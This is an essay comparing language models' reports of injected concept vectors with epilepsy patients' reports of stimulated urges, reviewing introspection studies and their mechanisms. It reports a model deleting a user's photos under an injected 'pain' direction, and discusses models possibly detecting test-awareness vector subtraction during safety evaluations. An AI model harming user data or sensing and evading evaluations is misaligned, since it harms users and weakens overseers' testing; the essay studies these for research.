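# Language models' reports of injected concepts compared with patients' reports of stimulated urges

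## What is injected, what is stimulated, and what a report can get right

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can report on its own internal state. Researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Electrical brain stimulation is a much older and similar method, in which a clinician passes a small current through part of an awake patient's brain and asks what the patient feels. In both cases, the researcher or clinician knows when the intervention was on and can check the report against that, which is rarely possible with ordinary self-reports from people or models.

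The comparison matters most for motives, because a person or a model might act on a want that someone else produced, and it is far from clear that either could tell.

### One trial of each

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject a "thought" into its processing, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. With nothing injected, the model reported none. When Lindsey added a vector made from text in capital letters, the model answered that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, something to do with loudness or shouting. It gave this answer before its own output contained any trace of the concept. Even at the best settings, only about one in five injection trials succeeds like this.

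*The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when researchers passed current through the anterior midcingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres, in two patients with epilepsy. In Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch recounts that one patient described heading toward a storm a couple of miles off, with a hill in the way, and asking himself how he was going to get over it. Both patients reported worry, but according to Live Science they stressed that it was not a negative feeling and that they felt motivated to deal with the problem. Their hearts also beat a little faster. The trial is useful because it included two controls, both described in HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation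 Boost Perseverance?* The patients felt none of these effects when the team applied the current 5 millimetres away, or when the team told them the current was on but applied none.

### Adding a vector to a model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, has 42 layers, and Llama 3 70B, a larger one from Meta, has 80. Each layer takes the list as input, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the numbers in it are the model's activations. Because each layer contributes by addition, anyone with access to the model's internals can also add numbers at a chosen layer, for example layer 28, and the layers from 29 onward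 will take them as input.

Choosing what to add is harder. A list of numbers is also a direction in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. To find the direction for bread, Lindsey would give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", record the activations just before the reply begins, do the same for other words, and subtract the average for those words from the activations for bread. Whatever the prompts share, such as the request, the grammar and the fact that a reply is due, mostly cancels. The remainder is meant to be the concept vector for bread. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on automating the choice of contrasting texts, warns that two sets of text often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing as well as in the concept, so the difference may encode those artefacts instead. Lindsey acknowledges that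 a vector may also carry meanings for the model besides the intended concept.

The injection itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the concept vector, α is the injection strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Setting α to zero gives a sham trial.

The layer and strength of an injection both affect whether the model reports it. In Opus 4.1, the detection trials worked best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Lindsey got the most successes at strengths 2 and 4, while weaker injections tended to go unreported and much stronger ones left the model rambling about the concept or producing garbled text. Lindsey applied the vector from just before the line that poses the question through the end of the answer, whereas Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*,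 altered only the last token of the prompt.

A strength of 2 in one paper may not equal a strength of 2 in another. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) rescales each vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the strength α, while Fonseca Rivera and Africa leave theirs at whatever length the subtraction produced. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, avoids this problem by stating the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. A dose of 0.6 means the added vector is 60% as long as the average activation.

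### Putting current into a brain

Doctors stimulate the cortex to help plan and guide surgery. If drugs fail to control a person's epilepsy and the seizures start in one small area, a surgeon may be able to remove that area. To find it, surgeons implant electrodes and leave them in for a few weeks. The team can also pass current through these electrodes to learn which tissue the patient needs. If current at some spot stops the patient from speaking, the surgeon tries to leave that spot alone. Surgeons do much the same during tumour operations, while the patient names pictures. Patients have to be awake for stimulation because the team identifies its effects from their speech, movements and descriptions.

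The practice goes back to 1874, when the American physician Robert Bartholow stimulated the brain of a conscious patient, caused her pain and, by Koch's account, probably hastened her death. Wilder Penfield, who founded the Montreal Neurological Institute in 1934, made it respectable. Fox writes in *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* that Penfield combined results from hundreds of patients into maps of brain function half a century before scanners could produce comparable ones.

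In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) drew on 63 epilepsy patients at Stanford. Clinicians there typically send 50 pulses a second for one or two seconds, at 2 to 10 milliamperes, between two neighbouring contacts on an electrode. Right afterwards they encourage the patient to describe whatever happened. They also include sham trials when the clinical situation allows.

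In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes that deliver pulses of current for as long as the treatment lasts. DBS controls tremor and rigidity in Parkinson's disease, and clinicians have tried it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder with less reliable results. Patients may live with the altered state for years, which makes it much harder to compare with their earlier state than it is for a mapping patient, who can compare a two-second event with the moment before.

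Neither kind of current resembles a concept vector. Koch estimates that one pair of mapping electrodes can change the excitability of a million or more nerve cells. *Mapping Epileptic Activity* notes that the resulting activity can travel along nerve fibres in both directions. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* adds that nobody can directly measure whether an effect comes from the stimulated site, a distant area or a whole sub-network. The effect clearly depends a lot on how the site is connected to other regions. Lyu and colleagues compared sites in the same patient, no more than 5 millimetres apart, where current produced a bodily experience at one and nothing at the other. The responsive sites differed from the silent ones in the strength of their connection to the posterior insula, a region that represents the state of the body.

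The clinician knows where the current went in and for how long, but not what content, if any, it corresponded to. An injected vector also spreads, since every later layer processes it, but the experimenter at least chose what to inject.

### Who has made the comparison

The fullest version is Laserson's blog essay *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, which starts from an experiment by the Stanford neuroscientist William Newsome. His group reported in 1990 that stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys biased their judgments of which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Newsome wished he could know what that was like for the monkey: did it see the dots move the other way, or did something drag its gaze to the wrong side? Laserson suggests that Claude is in the same position as the monkey but can answer. The essay is careful about how much the answers show, and grants that they leave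 open whether anyone is experiencing anything. But it doesn't discuss human patients with electrodes in their brains, who are a closer parallel to Claude and have been answering such questions for more than a century.

VentureBeat described concept injection as "inspired by neuroscience" but did not elaborate. Lindsey's paper has only a brief thought experiment in which someone stimulates neurons that drive a model to say "love", meant to show that blurting out a word is not introspection.

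Two searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no paper that systematically compares patients' reports with models' reports. The closest is probably *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), which simulated the effects of current inside artificial vision models and used the results to choose how to stimulate monkeys. The predicted shifts in the monkeys' choices correlated moderately with the actual ones (r = 0.53), but neither the monkeys nor the models reported on themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, instead contrasts humans with models, arguing that an experimenter cannot set a specific internal representation in a human and ask about it, so human studies must perturb the person through a stimulus. The first claim seems right, but the second overlooks the surgical patients, whose brain tissue is perturbed directly, although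 the content of the perturbation is not known.

### Bread is not a motive

An urge, want or preference is *induced* if it appears when the intervention is on and not under a sham intervention, with everything else the same. It is *endogenous* if it arises from the system's ordinary working. Neither definition depends on how the motive feels or what it is a motive for, so a wish to get up and walk can be endogenous on Monday and induced on Tuesday, if on Tuesday it came and went with the current. The evidence is what a patient says and does or, for a model, a change in what it chooses.

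The test compares conditions, so it can't be applied to a single act. Suppose a model picks some option in 20% of sham trials and 80% of trials with a vector. The vector has induced a preference, but the model would have made some of those choices anyway, and no one can tell which ones.

A concept such as bread does not meet the definition. Injecting it makes a topic active in the model, and nothing in Lindsey's trials suggests it makes the model want bread. Lindsey lists preferences and behavioural propensities among the things later experiments might inject. The two literatures therefore overlap only partly, because concept injection mostly concerns topics, while the stimulation reports relevant to motives concern urges, moods and intentions.

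Ferrara's study of a "pain" direction partly closes the gap. It gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. Under the pain direction the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, against 16% to 29% under a direction for sadness. That looks like an induced preference. In separate trials on neutral tasks, when Ferrara asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 attempts. Plain topics (ocean, bread, music) did leave faint traces in smaller models, mostly in the probabilities they gave to the matching labels. These results don't justify concluding that motives are harder to report than topics, because in the earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara found eight open models no better than chance at telling whether their computation had been altered at all.

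### Noticing, naming, tracing, owning

Suppose the injected concept is dust. A model might report that something is odd, that the odd thing concerns dust, or that somebody put it there. *Detection* is reporting that an induced state is present, with or without naming it. *Identification* is naming it. *Source attribution* is reporting whether it came from an outside intervention, the current input, or one's own processing.

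In practice, a report can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can detect an anomaly they cannot reliably name, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A patient could accurately describe a tingle in the left hand without knowing whether it came from the electrode or from lying awkwardly.

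Lindsey's standard question conflates detection with source attribution. The model reads in the prompt that someone may inject thoughts, so it already has a source for anything it notices. Surgical patients are in a similar position, since they know they have wires in their heads.

Experimenters can check whether a model has correctly identified an injected concept because they know which vector they injected. But when a patient says that the current made him feel he had to get through a storm, his description is usually the only evidence of what the current produced. Clinicians can check that the effect returns when they repeat the stimulation, grows with the current and vanishes under sham stimulation, and Lyu and colleagues discarded responses that failed those tests. The tests link the experience to the current, but they don't show whether the patient described it accurately.

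Ownership is a separate matter. To own an act, thought or want is to regard it as one's own rather than as imposed. A patient might notice and describe a new want, know that a machine caused it, and still feel that it is his, while another patient with the same information feels pushed. Researchers can show only that a model *reports* ownership. When Lindsey forced the word "bread" into a model's reply, the model ordinarily disowned it as an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the bread vector into its earlier activations.

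### Hits, false positives and d′

A bare detection rate means little, because a model that always answered yes would catch every injection. Scoring needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, and the false-positive rate is the share of sham trials on which it reports one anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study faint sights and sounds, combines them into a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

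d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence that varies from trial to trial and tends to be higher when a signal is present. The evidence follows one bell curve on trials with a signal and another on trials without, and d′ is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion, which can be high or low regardless of that distance. The model that always says yes has a very low criterion and a d′ of 0.

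Round figures like Lindsey's would be 20 hits in 100 injection trials and no false positives in 100 shams. (Lindsey's 20% also requires the model to name the concept, so this is only a sketch.) The formula breaks down at exactly 0%, where z is minus infinity. A common fix, the log-linear correction that *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies, adds 0.5 to each count of reports and 1 to each count of trials. The rates become 20.3% and 0.5%, and d′ comes to about 1.75. An observer with the same d′ and a neutral criterion would score about 81% hits and 19% false positives, so hit rates as different as 20% and 81% can reflect the same ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. The d′ estimate is uncertain, however, because a true false-positive rate of 3% would still produce no false positives in 100 shams about one time in twenty, and would lower d′ to about 1.

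Patients seem to give few false positives. Lyu and colleagues counted reports under sham in 3 of 1,837 trials. The hit rate is harder to determine. Koch notes that in an earlier Stanford atlas of more than 1,500 sites, over half of the stimulated sites produced no conscious perception. But a patient who reports nothing at such a site may not have missed anything, because the current may not have induced anything to report. Calculating d′ for detection of an induced state would require independent evidence that the current had produced one, and for moods and urges there usually isn't any.

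## How often models detect and name an injected concept

A model can describe its own state correctly without examining it, by repeating a sentence learned in training, guessing, or reading back what it has just written. What we can conclude from Claude Opus 4.1's 20% success rate therefore depends on the rules for counting a success. Lindsey based those rules on a definition of introspective awareness with four conditions.

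Accuracy means that the model's description of its state is true. Grounding means that the description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, only because it learned the phrase in training, the description is accurate but not grounded. Internality means that the state influences the description inside the model and not by way of its output. For example, if a vector makes a model write repeatedly about volcanoes, the model may remark on its obsession after a few sentences, but any reader could notice the same thing from the text.

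Metacognitive representation is harder to identify. The model must represent the fact that it has a thought before reporting it, rather than merely express the thought. Lindsey's example of a model stimulated to say "love" fails this condition because the model recognises nothing until it has said the word.

Lindsey did not test metacognitive representation directly, which he calls an important limitation. He tested it indirectly by asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Injecting "dust" makes the model more likely to say "dust", but gives it no obvious reason to answer "yes" to this question. To answer yes on injection trials and no on the others, the model has to compute something further from the injected activity, even if only that the activity doesn't fit the context.

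### What happens in a trial

Each trial is a short conversation. Lindsey tells the model that he is an interpretability researcher, someone who studies what goes on inside models. He says he has found patterns in its activity that correspond to concepts, and that he can inject these "thoughts" into its mind. He adds that he will do this on half of the trials and that the other half are controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, he asks whether it detects an injected thought. The injection starts just before that question, so the model reads the whole explanation before its activations are altered.

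For the systematic trials, Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words. Most name concrete things, such as dust, trumpets, denim and milk, but the list also includes peace and secrecy. He used the average over another 100 words to make the vectors. He tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and at layers spread evenly through each model. He ran 50 trials for every combination of model, layer and strength. He always injected a vector at the layer it came from, so a poor result at one layer could mean either that the model doesn't represent concepts cleanly there or that it does but can't use them in a report.

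Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, affirm that there was an injected thought, and name the right concept or something close to it. It also had to affirm the thought before mentioning the concept, so an answer that opened with the word failed. Answers like "Yes, I detect a volcano" also failed, because that sounds like a claim about the surroundings rather than a thought. An answer could affirm the thought and name the concept in the same sentence, as in "I think I detect an injected thought about" followed by the word.

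The rule about order ensures that the model's report draws on its internal state. Once the model has written "dust", it can read the word and infer that something odd has happened. If it reports noticing a thought before writing the word, it can't have got the idea from its own text.

### About one in five

Opus 4.1 and its predecessor Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at their best settings (for Opus 4.1, injection two thirds of the way through the layers at strength 2 or 4). None of the production models (the versions Anthropic offers to customers) reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The prompt puts the chance of an injection at 50%, so a model with no evidence might reasonably say yes half the time. Opus 4.1 says no by default, which reduces false positives but probably also makes it miss some injections.

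The 20% figure is rough, because about ten successes in 50 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. It is also the best result from a grid of layers and strengths, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. On the other hand, Lindsey describes the experiments as "kind of on hard mode" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, because they ask Claude to do something it never encountered in training. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, he similarly calls it interesting that the ability "emerged without training".

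Lindsey made 50 more vectors for each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 detected and named abstract nouns such as justice, betrayal and tradition most often, though it had some successes in every category. He compared the categories at strength 2, which means each vector was multiplied by 2. If the vectors for abstract nouns are longer than those for concrete nouns, they were injected more strongly, which could explain part of the difference.

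Even when an answer is successful, Lindsey vouches only for the detection and the name. When Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about shouting, it also described the thought as overly intense and unnaturally prominent. The experiment can't check those descriptions, and Lindsey suspects that the wording of the prompt encouraged them. Other answers expressed doubt about the source of the thought. When "secrecy" was injected, the model reported something to do with concealment but left open whether someone had injected it or the model was reflecting on the nature of the task.

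### Variation between models

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, were also the best at this task. Among the other models, Lindsey found no strong relationship between capability and performance, so the results are only limited support for the idea that introspection improves with general ability.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to matter a lot. Base models, which have not had this training, gave many false positives, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness. Some of these reported injected thoughts on a large share of the sham trials, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still had clearly more hits than false positives.

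The net score is the rate of correct identification minus the rate of false positives. It is a strict measure because a correct identification requires naming the concept, while any claim of an injected thought in a sham trial counts as a false positive. Suppose a base model claims a thought in 40% of sham trials and 70% of injection trials, but names the concept in only 10% of injection trials. Its net score would be −30 points, even though it claims a thought more often when a concept has been injected. A score at or below zero is good evidence that a model can't both detect and name a concept reliably, but it doesn't show whether the model can detect one.

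When the helpful-only version of Opus 4 claimed a thought on a sham trial, it most often named "elephant" or "apple". "Apple" also came up among the open models in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). A model that claims a thought must also name one, and it appears to draw on a few stock nouns to do so.

### Less interesting explanations

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model answer yes more often, out of agreeableness or uncertainty. He injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half concerned general facts, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half concerned the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections did not increase the number of yes answers. The model's answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used in the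 main comparisons.

This rules out a tendency to say yes to every question, but it is less decisive about a weaker bias toward yes. A model has strong grounds for denying that humans can breathe underwater and no such grounds for denying an injected thought, so a bias too small to change its answer to the first question might still change its answer to the second. The absence of false positives in the sham trials counts somewhat against this, since it shows that Opus 4.1's default answer to the injection question is also a firm no.

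Another possibility is that the vector gives the model an urge to talk about a concept such as milk, and that claiming to detect a thought about milk is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the last line of the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept it liked, so it could bring up milk without claiming to detect it. Opus 4.1 still reported and named the injected concept in 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual rate. This seems to answer the objection fairly well, although 50 trials are too few to reveal a modest drop.

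Lindsey also tested random vectors, which don't represent any particular concept. The model noticed none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed them in 9 of 100 trials. It reported no injection in 100 sham trials, so the nine detections are unlikely to be luck. The model can therefore notice a disturbance that isn't a concept, but the disturbance has to be much larger. At strength 4, the model detected reversed concept vectors, which subtract the concept instead of adding it, about as often as ordinary ones. With both random and reversed vectors, the things it named had no discernible pattern and included "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey thinks the model probably confabulated the names but may have genuinely detected the vectors.

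The result with reversed vectors is relevant to safety testing. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included subtracting a vector for awareness of being tested, to see how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Lindsey's paper pointed out that this works less well if models can detect the subtraction, but judged the ability too weak to make much difference yet.

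Another reader there accepted that the model detects something but questioned whether to call this "introspection". An injected signal comes from outside the system's normal processing, so noticing it could just be anomaly detection. The reader compared this to tapping someone on the shoulder and concluding from their reaction that they can also feel their own heartbeat. I think this is the experiment's most important limitation when comparing it with induced motives.

 

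An ordinary want is part of the system's normal working, and a detector for things that don't belong might never respond to one.

### How it goes wrong

Most trials fail, and in several ways. Some injections may be too weak for the model to detect. But models also fail to report some concepts at strengths that are enough for others, which Lindsey regards as a more genuine failure.

Sometimes the model denies detecting anything even though the concept appears in its answer. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly influenced the model's choice of words, but its denial was wrong. Lindsey allows that the model may have recognized the concept to some degree and that another process, such as an impulse to refuse, masked this.

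In other trials the recognition comes late, especially when Lindsey injects at later layers. One answer began with a denial, then described the model's mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters". The model then wrote that this was odd, changed its answer to yes, and described the word as having appeared in its mind in an unusual way. The grading rules count this as a failure because the word came before the yes, so the model could have inferred the injection from its own sentence.

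At high injection strengths, the concept dominates the model's response. With "dust" injected strongly, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it, apparently no longer treating itself as a language model. Lindsey calls this "brain damage". The useful range of strengths is therefore narrow, because the injection has to be strong enough for the model to detect but weak enough that it can still answer the question.

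### When nobody mentions injections

All of these trials begin with a warning that someone may be tampering with the model. To find out how much the warning matters, Lindsey dropped it and asked Opus 4.1 only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The answer was yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, at the best layer and strength 2. But only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. One described grand concert halls made of cognitive structure when "amphitheaters" was injected, and the other mentioned different textures of remembering when "memories" was injected.

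The rise from 20% to 42% is hard to interpret. The injections may have produced a disturbance that the model could notice but not name. Or they may have made it more likely to say yes to a question it didn't reliably answer no to, a possibility the spider-leg questions could not exclude. Opus 4.1 gave no false positives when Lindsey asked about injected thoughts, but it claimed an unusual experience 20% of the time with nothing injected. Its lack of false positives on Lindsey's question therefore doesn't show that its reports about itself are cautious in general.

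Lindsey also asked models what they were thinking about, or what was going on in their minds, again without mentioning injections. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models did. He considers this weaker evidence because an urge to talk about the concept would be enough to produce the answer.

Framing also affects open models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt reduced Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas a similar addition helped a Qwen model.

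The version without a warning is more relevant to induced motives, because someone trying to change a model's motives would be unlikely to warn it first. On this evidence, Opus 4.1 would seldom identify what had changed.

### Later Claude models

Lindsey ran his trials before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the injected-thought question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly using that model. Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials, but the test differed from Lindsey's, so the result does not necessarily show an improvement on the earlier 20%.

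The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, a claim to have detected an injected thought, and looked at which word the model would produce next. With nothing injected, the most likely word was "elephant". When they injected "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it completed the sentence with "lightning". The model never had to decide whether a thought had been injected, so the experiment measures identification and gives no detection rate. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as reporting what it noticed and doesn't mention that the researchers wrote the claim to have noticed something.

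The vectors also differed. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in its activations that, averaged over a thousand text samples, makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. Injecting such a direction and then leaving a blank for a word resembles the "love" example, in which the model only produces the word it is pushed toward. The resemblance is imperfect, because "lightning" appeared only where the sentence called for the content of the thought, not earlier in the answer.

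The researchers then split concept vectors made by Lindsey's method into a combination of up to 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. But when the researchers injected the two parts separately, the combination made the model name the concept nearly as often as the pure word directions did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. If Opus 4.1 works the same way, most of what Lindsey injected contributed little to naming, and a concept could be strongly present in a model without being in a form the model can report.

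*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used the same kind of supplied answer with two Mamba-type models, which have a different internal design. The injected word was the top prediction for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in the other, but the paper states that this does not establish spontaneous detection. The method is like telling a surgical patient that the current has just produced a feeling and asking only what the feeling was. The patient might describe a real sensation very well, but would also be expected to name one after a sham trial, just as the model answers "elephant" when no concept has been injected.

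## What the model's detection responds to

A vector for lightning has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so something in the model must turn one into the other. Anthropic doesn't release the internals of its Claude models, so most research on how this happens uses open models, whose activations anyone can record and change.

### How a disturbance becomes a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection process in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, and the team used his prompt. They made vectors for 500 concepts and injected them at layer 37. At strength 4, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of injection trials and in none of the sham trials. Detection rates varied widely between concepts. The model detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments".

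In each layer of the model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP transforms the numbers at each token separately. The team replaced one MLP's output at a time during injection trials with its average output from sham trials. Doing this at layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. They also copied each MLP's output from injection trials into sham trials, and only layer 45's output made the model report an injected thought significantly more often.

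The team used transcoders to see what the MLPs were doing. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that splits its computation into many features. Each feature is a pattern that becomes active for a particular kind of content, such as geological terms.

In layers 45 to 61, the researchers found "gate" features that push the answer toward "no". These gates tend to be most active when there is no injection, and the strongest one becomes less active whether a concept vector is added or subtracted. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their normal level during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection-trial values in sham trials, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that push hardest toward "yes" made no meaningful difference. Gemma therefore seems to answer "yes" mostly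 because the injection suppresses its default "no".

The features that switch off the gates, which the team calls "evidence carriers", sit earlier, mainly in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the model's activations move in a particular direction, and each suppresses the gates a little. One responds to "granite" because it tracks geological terms, while others track interjections and informal changes of subject. No single carrier could detect disturbances in general, but hundreds of thousands of them together cover a great many directions. When the team removed the carriers that feed the strongest gate, that gate became about twice as active. Removing only the top-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, which makes sense if the evidence is spread thinly over many features.

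This account also explains some of the model's misses. A concept like "monuments" activates carriers but suppresses the gates less than "trees" does, so the model still gives its default answer, "no".

Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms from detecting it. When the team supplied the claim of detection, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Gemma named the right concept in 57.7% of trials, and in 46.2% after the team reset the gates. Detection worked best when the team injected the concept in the middle layers, whereas naming kept improving toward the last layers, where an added vector passes through few further layers before it affects the choice of word.

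Transcoders only approximate the model they describe, and nearly all of this circuit work was done on one model. The role of attention is also unclear, and no single part of it was critical to detection in Gemma.

### Preference training and the default "no"

The base version of Gemma, before post-training, claimed an injected thought in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of sham trials, so it could not tell them apart. The main gate also responded much more weakly in the base model.

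Macar and colleagues then looked for the training stage that makes the difference, using OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo still gave many false positives. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. After DPO, false positives fell to about zero, while the model still detected some injections.

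The team's own training runs suggest that detection depends on comparing answers during training. A model trained with DPO, which compares preferred answers with rejected ones, had a hit rate 14.4 points above its false-positive rate, while a model trained only to imitate the preferred answers had a hit rate 13.5 points below its false-positive rate. The subject of the training data mattered little, since any one subject area produced some effect. The team did not find out why the comparison has this effect.

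Post-training also teaches models to refuse certain requests, and the team suspected that it teaches them to deny having thoughts. Refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations, so the team removed that direction from Gemma. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

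Much of the gain in detection after the refusal tendency is removed could come from a greater tendency to say yes, rather than a sharper ability to detect injections. After the removal, d′, the measure of how well a model tells injection trials from sham trials, is about 1.8. Before it, no false positives were observed, so d′ depends on what the true false-positive rate was. A true rate of 0.5% would give a d′ of about 1.3, and a rate of 0.1% would give about 1.85.

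The team got a clearer improvement by training one vector on 400 concepts and adding it to the model in every trial. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 points with no false positives.

### Signals behind a denial

A model with a strong tendency to answer "no" might carry information about an injection and still deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed and reuses them later, so the injection could affect the answer only through those results.

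By default, injecting a concept barely changed the average probability of a "yes", which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how earlier internal states can reach later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The difference between injection and sham trials appeared around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials with some prompts. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in two much larger models. On trials where those models denied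 an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in sham trials.

Gates like Gemma's might cause the late drop in this other model, but nobody has tested that. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention post-training as one possible cause. They also suggest that a model may have learned from ordinary text that claims of this kind are unlikely, or may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions.

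Detection depends heavily on how the question is worded. Asking whether some concept "seems particularly salient" gave 68% to 84% accuracy, where 50% is chance, and the best result came with a page of meaningless filler text in the prompt. Success on this question is weaker evidence of self-monitoring, because a model could answer correctly just by having the concept active. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained it to favour a concept, it did about as well as when they described the injection correctly. The model apparently did not detect how the change had been made, which is a large part of source attribution.

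### An anomaly without a name

Lederman and Mahowald tested how well models that detect an injected concept can identify it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths, in almost 88,000 trials altogether. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of trials at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Llama's best figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false positive, but there were only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so true false-positive rates of several percent are possible.

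Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended toward concrete, pleasant words even after the researchers excluded "apple". If the models had partial access to the content, an injected "sadness" might produce guesses with a related meaning, like "grief".

Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when someone asks it to name a word, which partly explains its preference for "apple" under injection. Llama gives "apple" only about 0.01% for the same request, so its preference under injection remains unexplained.

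Further experiments separated detecting from naming. In the original prompt, the model says "Ok" before the question. Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread". That raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. The out-of-place word caused no false positives when there was no injection, so the models were not simply reacting to odd text. In another test, they stopped injecting as soon as Qwen began to answer. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later.

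Lederman and Mahowald also found that Qwen usually said "yes" early in its answer, often with its first token. Wrong guesses such as "apple" came about 12 words into the answer, while correct names took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the injection layer. The model seems to detect something unusual first and then produce a default guess, unless the vector has had time to push it toward the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a 1977 theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice something real and make up an account of it afterwards.

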